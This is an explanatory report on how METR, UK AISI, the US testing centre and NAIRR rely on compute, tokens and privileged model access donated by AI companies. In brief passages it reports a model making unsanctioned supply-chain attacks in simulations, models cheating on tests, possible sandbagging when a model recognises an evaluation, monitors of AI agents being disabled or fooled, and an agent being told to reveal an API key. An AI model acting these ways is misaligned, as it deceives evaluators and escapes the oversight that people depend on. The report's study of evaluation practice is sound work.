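# Dependence of public AI oversight on compute and credits donated by AI companies

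## What AI oversight needs from AI companies

Public oversight of AI is the testing and study of AI systems by people outside the companies that build them. Government institutes, nonprofit organisations and universities do this work, and much of it runs on computing power and model access that AI companies supply, often for free. For example, METR, a US nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. The allowances are large. METR (2026) reported that thieves who stole one of its access keys in March 2026 used up credits worth about $600,000 in three weeks.

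With enough money, METR could buy most of those tokens, but not permission to test an unreleased model, because nobody sells that. Every overseer described here needs some things it could pay for and others that only a developer can grant.

### Who tests models and who supports research

METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department all test AI models. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. Developers give it access voluntarily. In an evaluation published in September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier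 OpenAI models had.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

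CAISI has little money for its work. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked there in 2024, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what was left in its own budget. He added that Stanford had lent him to the institute at no cost to the government. By November 2026, the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

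The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers and teachers computing, data and models, but does not test models for the government. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has since supported more than 600 research projects, by the NSF's count, with contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run its new operations centre, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

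NAIRR exists mainly for university researchers. Some use AI as a tool, for instance in climate science. Others test AI models and publish what they find, usually with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

### Computing, credits and tokens

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or test AI models. Researchers often measure it in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work, and one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Few laboratories own enough chips for large experiments, so most rent time on chips in cloud companies' data centres.

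A company can help a research programme by giving computing time instead of cash. Such a gift of goods or services is called an in-kind contribution. It often takes the form of cloud credits, which are vouchers that the recipient can spend only on the provider's own services. Credits are usually limited in time and valued at list price, so a million dollars in credits may cost the donor much less than a million dollars.

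A developer's choice of how to release a model determines whether researchers can study it on rented chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and run the model on any suitable machine. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and the American centre assessed it. A closed model runs only where its developer allows. Outsiders use it through an API, which sends their requests to the developer's or a host's servers and returns the answers.

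AI companies charge for use of their models by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Testing uses tokens quickly. A hypothetical evaluation with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt would use two billion tokens, costing $20,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. The random error in the result shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it would take four times as many attempts and cost $80,000. Even a well-funded body has reason to economise. UK AISI, for example, has released optstop, a tool that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough.

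### Levels of model access

Paying customers get the released version of a model, with its safeguards switched on and a cap on how many requests they may send. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* why this access is a poor basis for judging danger. Safeguards can hide what a model can do, since a model that refuses to write a cyberattack may score the same as one that is unable to. Request caps can prevent evaluators from making enough attempts for a statistically significant result. And by the time the public version is available, the company has already decided to release it.

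Beyond ordinary use, the paper distinguishes three depths of access:

- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send requests and read what comes back. It can still be far more than a customer gets, because the developer may offer an unreleased model, a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, or the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers.
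- **Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each token, and permission to train it further on the evaluator's own data.
- **White-box access** opens the internals fully, including the activations (the numbers the model computes as it works), and lets evaluators change them.

Deeper access can also save compute. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator limited to sampling 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read token probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check, but it shows why free tokens can't fully replace deeper access.

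Developers have real reasons to limit access to their models. Token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and a leaked helpful-only version would be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by giving evaluators tools for deeper access through an API, while keeping the weights on their own servers.

Testing bodies already get some access that ordinary customers do not. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. METR has keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards, and treats these keys as more sensitive than its keys to public models. It guards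 most closely what companies tell it about model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than it had received in earlier engagements.

Outside evaluators also need enough time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators on such schedules usually have time to run only the tests they already have, not to build new ones or repeat those that failed.

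### Three kinds of dependence

An overseer's exposure to a supplier depends on how easily it could switch to another. Donations of general computing, ordinary use of a closed model, and privileged access to a closed model differ greatly in how easily an overseer could replace them.

| What the overseer receives | Who supplies it | Can money replace the gift? | What is lost if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
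| General computing | Many cloud companies and chip makers, and public supercomputing centres | Yes, at market price and after some delay | Experiments pause or shrink until someone pays for other machines |
| Ordinary use of a closed model | Its developer, sometimes also cloud hosts that the developer has licensed | Yes, while the developer is willing to sell | Tests of that model; other research can often switch models |
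| Privileged access to a closed model | Its developer alone | No, since there is no market | Tests before release, without safeguards or with hidden reasoning in view |

General computing is the easiest to replace. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip makers Cerebras and Groq have all pledged some form of it to NAIRR, and the Department of Energy pledged time on Summit, a government supercomputer. A researcher who loses one of these can move to another, but has to adapt software, copy data and find the money. A university group with no budget for chips may be unable to find that money and have to end its project.

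Researchers who use a closed model as a tool depend less on its developer than evaluators who test the model itself. Anthropic offered NAIRR access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. If that offer ended, they could probably switch to another company's model or an open-weight one, but an evaluator testing what Claude can do needs access to Claude. The same model may be available from several hosts. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. A second host helps if the first has an outage or raises its price, but it helps less if the developer objects to a customer, because the host sells the model under the developer's licence.

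Privileged access has no published price, and computing power cannot replace it. The UK institute, AISI, has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, so a cloud company could hardly stop its work by withdrawing credits. AISI still says it relies on early access to leading models and a privileged view of how companies develop them. More public computing would not let it run a closed model whose weights are on a company's servers.

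Companies grant this access because they benefit from it. Reich thinks a developer that submits to government testing can credibly say that someone else checks its work, and may be better protected from liability if something goes wrong. He thought this made the original agreements easy to negotiate, and in March 2025 he knew of no company that had left them. He did not observe the talks directly, but his account is consistent with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signing new testing agreements in May 2026. The incentive lasts only as long as a company expects outside testing to help it more than harm it.

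### Gifts, purchases and the position of the donor

If METR paid for its tokens, it could decide how much testing to do within its budget, and no company could reduce that amount by donating fewer tokens the following year. However, a company could still refuse to sell to METR, and METR's privileged access would remain at the company's discretion.

A donor can also influence what researchers study. Anthropic tied its NAIRR offer to climate research, and OpenAI set aside part of its offer for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. These are reasonable subjects, but researchers with cash could have chosen their own.

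Donated tokens can compromise an evaluator, though perhaps less than money would, since they cannot pay salaries directly and are worthless outside the donor's service. If the evaluator would have bought the tokens anyway, the gift frees the same sum for salaries. If it could not have afforded them, the gift lets it run tests it otherwise could not, and its output comes to depend on the donor. Because the gift is valuable in both cases, METR's refusal of company money does not by itself settle whether it is independent of the companies.

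The conflict of interest also depends on who the donor and recipient are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the models that evaluators test, so each has a direct interest in what an evaluator writes about its products. Nvidia and the cloud companies mostly sell to those developers, so they have more interest in the general direction of policy and research than in any single result. A harsh report on one model would do little harm to a chip seller's sales, particularly if customers moved to a rival that buys the same chips, but a finding that led governments to slow the whole industry would reduce them. The recipient matters because a gift from OpenAI to METR supports an organization that evaluates OpenAI's models, while the same gift to NAIRR reaches researchers who mostly do not.

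Several donors, including Google, both develop AI models and run large cloud businesses. Amazon pledged cloud credits to NAIRR and has worked with METR on a trial assessment of Amazon's own AI risks. Microsoft pledged Azure credits to NAIRR, sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and has agreed to let the American centre test models that Microsoft develops itself.

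## Company donations to US public research computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) opened in January 2024 as a two-year pilot that the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. In its launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF called the pilot a proof of concept that should attract the investment needed for a full national system. Most of the companies donated access to machines, software or models that they continued to own and run.

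### What companies and agencies pledged

Nvidia and Microsoft made the largest pledges with a stated dollar value. The table sets theirs beside four others from NSF's list of contributions.

| Donor | What it pledged | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,000 node-months on its DGX Cloud service, plus software licences and training | $30 million, of which $24 million is computing |
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to models, including OpenAI's | $20 million for the credits |
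| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Credits for at least 20 research projects | None |
| Voltage Park | One million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | None |
| OpenAI | Model access for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts | Up to $1 million |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten climate researchers | None |

A DGX node is a server with eight GPUs, so Nvidia's 1,000 node-months equal 8,000 months on a single GPU. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in FedTech's *When It Comes to Integrating AI Into Agencies' Work* (2024) valued the rest of the gift at $4.5 million for 1,000 software licences and about $1.5 million for courses, workshops and hackathons. Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips through the cloud, joined after the launch. OpenAI also offered up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.

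The pledges on NSF's list with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, of which Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million. The full value is higher because AWS, Google, Cerebras and several others gave no dollar value for their pledges.

Federal agencies were to contribute tens of millions of dollars in support to the pilot, about as much as the private sector, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. A closer comparison isn't possible because NSF's list gives no dollar values for the federal share. The Department of Energy offered supercomputer time and the National Institutes of Health offered biomedical computing platforms, while most other agencies offered datasets, software or expertise. University supercomputers also took NAIRR projects, including Expanse and Voyager in San Diego, according to SDSC (2024), which runs them.

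Some projects needed both public and private machines. Nvidia reported in June 2026 that a University of Michigan team had built a family of AI models for chemistry on a 40-GPU Nvidia cluster it received through NAIRR. The team also used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a government supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The Nvidia cluster would have taken almost seven months of non-stop use to supply that many hours.

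### How a donation reaches a researcher

A donation starts with an offer to NSF. According to the NAIRR Pilot's description of its governance, an office of federal officials recruits donors and writes the policies on how they take part, and a committee of the contributing agencies reviews the office's work. The company decides what to offer and how much, and agencies cannot require it to give more. Agencies may accept gifts only where the law allows it.

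NAIRR lists company donations in a public catalogue alongside the government's own machines. Some terms still depend on the provider. Eligibility, privacy and security can differ between resources, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a team with medical records may have to rule out a machine that would otherwise suit it. NAIRR may remove a resource from the catalogue once projects have claimed the whole contribution, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

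Researchers at US universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply to the NAIRR pilot, as can small companies with federal grants. A full request requires a three-page proposal that justifies the amount of computing. Applicants can name a resource or ask NAIRR to choose one. By September 2025, small requests, up to a set cap, also had a quicker route, with a short project description and an award within two weeks, according to slides in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

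NAIRR doesn't pay for anyone's time, so applicants need other money to do the research. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's office of advanced cyberinfrastructure, compared NAIRR to a telescope, which astronomers use while grants from elsewhere pay for their work. Donated chips are therefore of little help to a group without a grant.

An allocations group working under a federal grant or cooperative agreement runs the review. For the first round, the criteria in NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* included the project's fit with the round's theme, feasibility, readiness to start and need for advanced computing, as well as the team's experience. Researchers who apply by the 15th of a month typically get a decision by the end of the following month. If a good proposal needs more of a resource than is available, NAIRR moves the project to another resource if it can.

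Donors can influence the size of an award. Nvidia's contribution gave each team at least four nodes for at least a month, a minimum worth $96,000 at Nvidia's own valuation. Its pledge of 1,000 node-months would cover at most 250 awards of that size. Awards this large suit a team training a model, but are more than a team needs for a few hundred GPU-hours of testing.

Once the award starts, researchers work on the donor's machines, often with help from its staff. Taxpayers pay for part of this help. For example, NSF funded a separate grant to help researchers use their awards on Nvidia's DGX Cloud effectively, according to SDSC.

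Awards also have time limits. NAIRR expected projects from its first call to finish within six months, and its May 2024 call extended awards to twelve months. A donor can set a shorter deadline for its own credits. In 2025, Microsoft offered up to three projects as much as $3.5 million each in Azure credits, according to the University of Central Florida's notice *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). Projects could start on 1 October 2025 and had to end by 15 June 2026, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. A team would have had to spend more than $400,000 in credits a month to use the maximum award in that time.

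### How far donors choose the projects

Donors have no formal role in ordinary reviews as NAIRR describes them, but they can still affect which projects go ahead. They can do this most directly through earmarks, such as Anthropic's for climate research. For its larger Nvidia clusters, Microsoft preferred projects that could start immediately and keep the chips fully busy, according to Microsoft's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025). That favours experienced teams with large, steady workloads over teams that run a test, study the answers for a week and then run another. Voltage Park's staff also work with NAIRR's to match researchers with suitable resources, according to NSF.

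Microsoft had much more say over its awards, which were worth up to $3.5 million each. They belonged to a track called Deep Partnerships, which has its own offers, dates and review and has companies work closely with the researchers. Microsoft sought out the projects and welcomed all proposals, but said it was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Its finalists included teams working on low-carbon cement, carbon capture, Alzheimer's disease and chip design. Whoever made the final choice, Microsoft had already set the number of awards and their maximum size. Three full awards would total $10.5 million, just over half of Microsoft's original pledge if the credits came out of that pledge.

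The terms were still looser than those of some company grants. Nvidia runs its own programme for university faculty, which offers up to 30,000 GPU-hours per award. An Nvidia panel decides the final amount, and unused hours expire after six months, according to Nvidia (2026). Applicants must also use Nvidia's pretrained models or make extensive use of its software, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. In NAIRR's ordinary process, by contrast, a company can give chips without judging the proposals, and researchers can choose among many suppliers.

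### How many projects concerned AI safety

NSF expected the NAIRR pilot to support up to 50 projects at first and perhaps 400 eventually. The pilot had supported more than 670 by March 2026, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki, and more than 700 by June, according to Nvidia. These totals include projects on government machines, so they overstate what company donations alone supported. NSF also counts 6,000 students who used NAIRR.

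NSF's overview does not break the projects down by subject, so it is unclear how many concerned AI safety or trustworthiness. At the launch, NSF named safe, secure and trustworthy AI first among the research the pilot would support. But the May 2024 call listed 13 focus areas, including cancer treatment, farming and advanced manufacturing, and only one of them mentioned AI safety. The projects that Nvidia and Microsoft have publicised are nearly all in science, health and engineering. Companies pick such examples to appeal to the public, so the examples are weak evidence about the whole programme, but they are consistent with safety being a small part of it.

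Any count would also depend on what qualifies. Michael Littman, then a division director at NSF, told reporters at the launch that the meaning of "trustworthy AI" was still being worked out. One of Microsoft's finalists has "trustworthy" in its title and is meant to let AI agents tune chip-design software without making unsafe changes to the code. This may be useful safety engineering, but a regulator would learn little from it about the risks of a new commercial model.

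Littman also said researchers were "itching to pick apart these models and see what makes them tick". NAIRR can support that work on open-weight models, which researchers can run on donated chips. For closed models, OpenAI's credits are the only pledge on NSF's list that sets aside a sum for safety research. The full $1 million would pay for a lot of ordinary testing, equal to 50 of the hypothetical $20,000 evaluations described earlier, but the credits alone don't give researchers privileged access.

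### What a million GPU-hours is worth

Voltage Park described its gift in GPU-hours, which are easier to interpret than dollars. Its million GPU-hours equal about 114 chips running non-stop for a year. Nvidia's 1,000 node-months come to about 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 667 chips running for a year. Nvidia therefore gave almost six times as much chip time as Voltage Park, though the chips may not have been of the same type.

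Nvidia valued its gift of 1,000 node-months on DGX Cloud at $24 million, a list price of $24,000 per node-month. A node-month is 5,840 GPU-hours (eight chips for 730 hours), so the price is about $4.11 per GPU-hour. At that rate, Voltage Park's million GPU-hours would be worth $4.1 million. The rate is probably too high for chip time alone, because DGX Cloud also includes Nvidia's software and technical support.

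The open-market price of similar chips may be quite different. At a hypothetical $2.50 per hour, the same gift would be worth $2.5 million. This lower figure is a better measure of what NAIRR gained, because NSF would have had to pay another supplier that much. Even this overstates the gain if researchers would have spent the money on something else, such as another member of staff.

The cost to the donor depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. If paying customers would have rented every hour, the donor gives up the market price. If the chips would have stood idle, the donor has already paid for them, and the gift costs little more than electricity and support. If a chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million chip-hours would use $130,000 of electricity, about 3% of their value at Nvidia's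 rate. Most gifts probably fall between these two cases.

Software licences and cloud credits can cost the donor even less. An extra licence costs almost nothing to issue, so Nvidia's $4.5 million in licences may have cost it very little. If a credit expires unused, the donor provides no computing for it but may still count it in the total it announces.

### The Genesis Mission

Company pledges became much larger with the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads much of the work. The programme funds science rather than oversight of AI, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

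On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which then included the department's 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations. The commitments covered computing, credits, access to AI models, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Google's share included $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to Google Cloud (2026). That month, more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

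Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, and OpenAI pledged $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, therefore pledged about $700 million in total. The October total may include some of the July commitments, so adding the two could count the same pledge twice.

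According to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia will spread the money among university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, but has not disclosed the split. Not all of it is therefore free computing for scientists, and support for a cloud provider could be a business investment as much as a gift. Still, the pledge averages $200 million a year, compared with $15 million a year for Nvidia's NAIRR contribution.

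National Compute, a new company that pools computing capacity from large technology and infrastructure firms, planned to add $100 million in credits. International Business Times' *Trump's AI Science Push Gets $100 Million Boost* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the plan who spoke to POLITICO. At Nvidia's 2024 rate of $4.11 per GPU-hour, the credits would buy about 24 million hours, enough to run roughly 2,800 GPUs for a year. Depending on the company's contracts with its suppliers, pooling could make the gift less reliant on any one chip owner.

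Companies also have more influence over project selection in Genesis than in NAIRR. In a $293 million funding round, large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply, and officials encouraged small teams to find one. Wilkinson reported that more companies took part in the first 278 team awards than any other type of organisation. The partner need not be a donor, and the government still chooses the winners, but a large team that no company wants to join cannot apply. That rule may be reasonable for research on batteries or fusion, where companies will have to build the results, but it would be a poor one for research on the risks of the companies' own products.

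### Where Genesis meets model testing

Genesis is connected to AI oversight mainly through NIST, the parent agency of the testing centre CAISSI. When Trump launched Genesis, he called for coordination with NIST, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, according to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025). NIST joined in August 2026 through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), not through CAISSI. A credit for materials research does not add to CAISSI's testing budget.

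Some companies that donate to Genesis also have testing agreements with CAISSI. Google, for example, donates tokens and credits to Genesis, and Google DeepMind has a voluntary testing agreement with CAISSI. If CAISSI wanted stricter terms, officials elsewhere in the government might worry about losing the company's support for science. This is a possible source of pressure, not a documented case. It is worth watching because OpenAI's pledge to Genesis alone equals 20 years of CAISSI's budget.

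### The case for the gifts and the risk of lock-in

NSF argues that donated computing reaches people who would otherwise have none. In Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, Antypas named small and rural institutions, and those that serve underrepresented groups, as the ones NAIRR most wanted to reach. NSF also argues that neither government nor industry could meet the need alone, particularly for risky early research with no commercial use yet. Cloud companies often reserve their most advanced systems for large customers on long contracts, as International Business Times noted, so a donor may be able to offer computing time that a university would struggle to buy.

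Donated chips have made some practical work possible. Boston University used Nvidia computing from NAIRR to develop a language model that drafts reports on disease outbreaks. The institute's director said that a report that used to take experts several hours now takes about two minutes. Nvidia published this account, and the director's claim is about speed, not accuracy.

The donors describe their motives as partly public-spirited. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) presents its pledge as part of a longer record of supporting academic research, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said that NAIRR would be critical to developing trustworthy AI. Nvidia also expected to benefit. Its spokesperson told FedTech that researchers would use its products in ways the company had not designed them for, and that it would use the experience to improve them. Some donors have also supported public funding.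 IBM endorsed a bill to authorise NAIRR and called for its full funding. Darío Gil, who made that statement as IBM's research director, now leads Genesis at the Department of Energy.

Critics mainly object that such gifts train researchers to use the donors' products. SecurityBrief US, a technology news site, made this point about Google's Genesis commitment. By giving credits, software and user accounts instead of cash, Google ties its support to the use of its own cloud and AI. The same applies to much of NAIRR. Nvidia's gift included courses in its own tools, and Microsoft's $3.5 million awards came with access to Microsoft Discovery, its AI platform for research. A student who learns one company's tools, or a laboratory that writes its software around them, has a reason to keep using them after the credits end.

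The strength of this effect depends on what researchers would have used without the gifts. Many would probably have chosen Nvidia chips anyway. The Michigan chemistry team used an Nvidia software package to move its work between the donated cluster and Polaris, so it was not tied to one data centre, but both machines used Nvidia chips. Gifts from smaller chip makers such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova could have the opposite effect, because they let researchers try alternatives for free.

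NAIRR sometimes moves approved projects from the resource they requested to another with spare capacity. NSF could estimate how much a free award changes what researchers use later by tracking what these teams use after their awards end and comparing them with similar teams that got their first choice.

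## Free tokens and model access for evaluators

When a company gives computing to NAIRR, a federal programme, NAIRR decides who uses it. Evaluators, however, usually negotiate directly with the developers whose models they test. The terms vary with each agreement, and METR has worked under quite different terms with the same company within a few months.

### What METR receives

At least six developers have given METR model access and free tokens. METR names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds xAI. Neither list gives amounts. METR also uses the tokens for work other than evaluations, so a company's gift can support work unrelated to that company's models.

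METR accepts no payment for its assessments. Its money comes mostly from foundations and individual donors, but UK AISI also funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to buy a lot of tokens.

METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test these models without asking permission because they are open-weight.

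METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what a partnership adds. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided API access to the final model before its public release, to a "railfree" version, and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to METR's questions about risk.

Models sometimes cheat on tests, and reading a model's raw reasoning can help an evaluator work out whether the model solved a task or exploited a bug. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

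Access to a model's reasoning can show whether the model is deliberately underperforming. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers could recognise a METR test and decide to play down its abilities. An evaluator who sees only the answer would have trouble distinguishing this from a real lack of ability.

In exchange for this access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text. METR says the teams' review did not change its conclusions.

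Anthropic set different terms for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) reports that it worked under an unpaid agreement and had API access for 10 business days, half of what the EU's code of practice treats as the minimum for most evaluations. METR ran five tasks in that time. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

### Working inside the companies

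Some of METR's most valuable access is to AI companies' internal models, practices and systems, and has little to do with tokens. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned how the companies' staff used them. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than testing a single model when it goes on sale, because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

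METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

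Confidentiality can make tokens hard to replace, even for data analysis, where METR could otherwise have bought them from any developer. Anthropic would probably not have let METR send confidential company data to a competitor's model, so METR's choice was likely between Anthropic's models and an open-weight model on approved machines.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this arrangement "employee-like access". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information.

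Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard more clearly than the operational part, because its staff worked in Anthropic's offices with equipment, data and tokens that Anthropic supplied. Outside financial auditors also work with a client's records, often on the client's premises, but the law often requires companies to have their accounts audited, while Anthropic chose to invite METR.

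Access also creates work for the evaluator. When a developer lends METR an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. They work on a separate, secret copy of METR's code. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on a developer, and METR warns them that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal confidential information. METR pays for the training, software and staff time that these rules require.

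### The stolen key

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The server held an API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models and charges the use to the key's owner. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, told an agent to reveal the key, and used the key for three weeks.

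The stolen credits were worth about $600,000, or more than $28,000 a day. The developer had given them to METR for free, so the figure is their commercial value and not a cash loss, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out. METR has not named the developer.

METR says it missed the theft partly because its own experiments use so many tokens. Its staff were also used to odd error messages when testing unreleased models, and not all of them could see on the internal dashboard when a key was hitting its request limits. METR also wrote that, because it wasn't paying, "there was no natural token spend ceiling". It couldn't set a spending limit on keys of this kind either.

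Developers can cap the free credits they give evaluators. If the developer had given METR $100,000 in credits, the thief would have used them up in about four days at the average rate, and METR would have noticed when its own work stopped. Instead, METR's allowance was so large that $600,000 of theft went unnoticed for weeks. The developer could also have caught the theft, since every request the thief made ran on its servers or a host's, but METR raised the alarm.

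A large allowance lets an evaluator's researchers repeat an experiment or follow up a strange result without asking whether it is worth the money. But it also gives them less reason to track what their work would cost at commercial prices, which METR would need to know if a donor withdrew. METR has since added spending alerts to its API keys where it can.

The stolen key gave access only to public models. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weaknesses, and METR shut down nearly all its public-facing services while it investigated. Around the same time, METR discovered that it had accidentally put some outputs from sensitive models in a database that outsiders could have accessed through a bug. It found no sign that the attackers had accessed the database. METR has since hired a security lead and is expanding its security staff. Evaluators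 with privileged access are attractive targets, and small ones may be unable to afford the protection that developers expect.

### UK AISI and the Alignment Project

UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Access has since deepened. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both institutes versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents about its safeguards, and live scores from the classifiers that screen conversations for harmful content. Testers can use those scores to see which attacks a classifier missed, whereas an ordinary user can see only whether the model answered.

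Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI for joint safety research. Agreements like this make access more predictable, but they are voluntary.

AISI could probably pay for its tokens if developers stopped supplying any for free. Credits worth $600,000, the amount stolen from METR, would cost less than 1% of AISI's annual budget of £66 million.

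Companies also support AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers who work on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. Researchers could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits.

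By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft had also joined, but the government's announcement gave no separate figure for it.

OpenAI said its contribution would fund more of the projects that the Alignment Project had already vetted, and would not influence how projects were chosen. If so, OpenAI had little chance to steer that round towards its own interests. It could have more influence over later rounds, even without sitting on a panel, because AISI will want donors to give again and may avoid projects that would embarrass them. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this.

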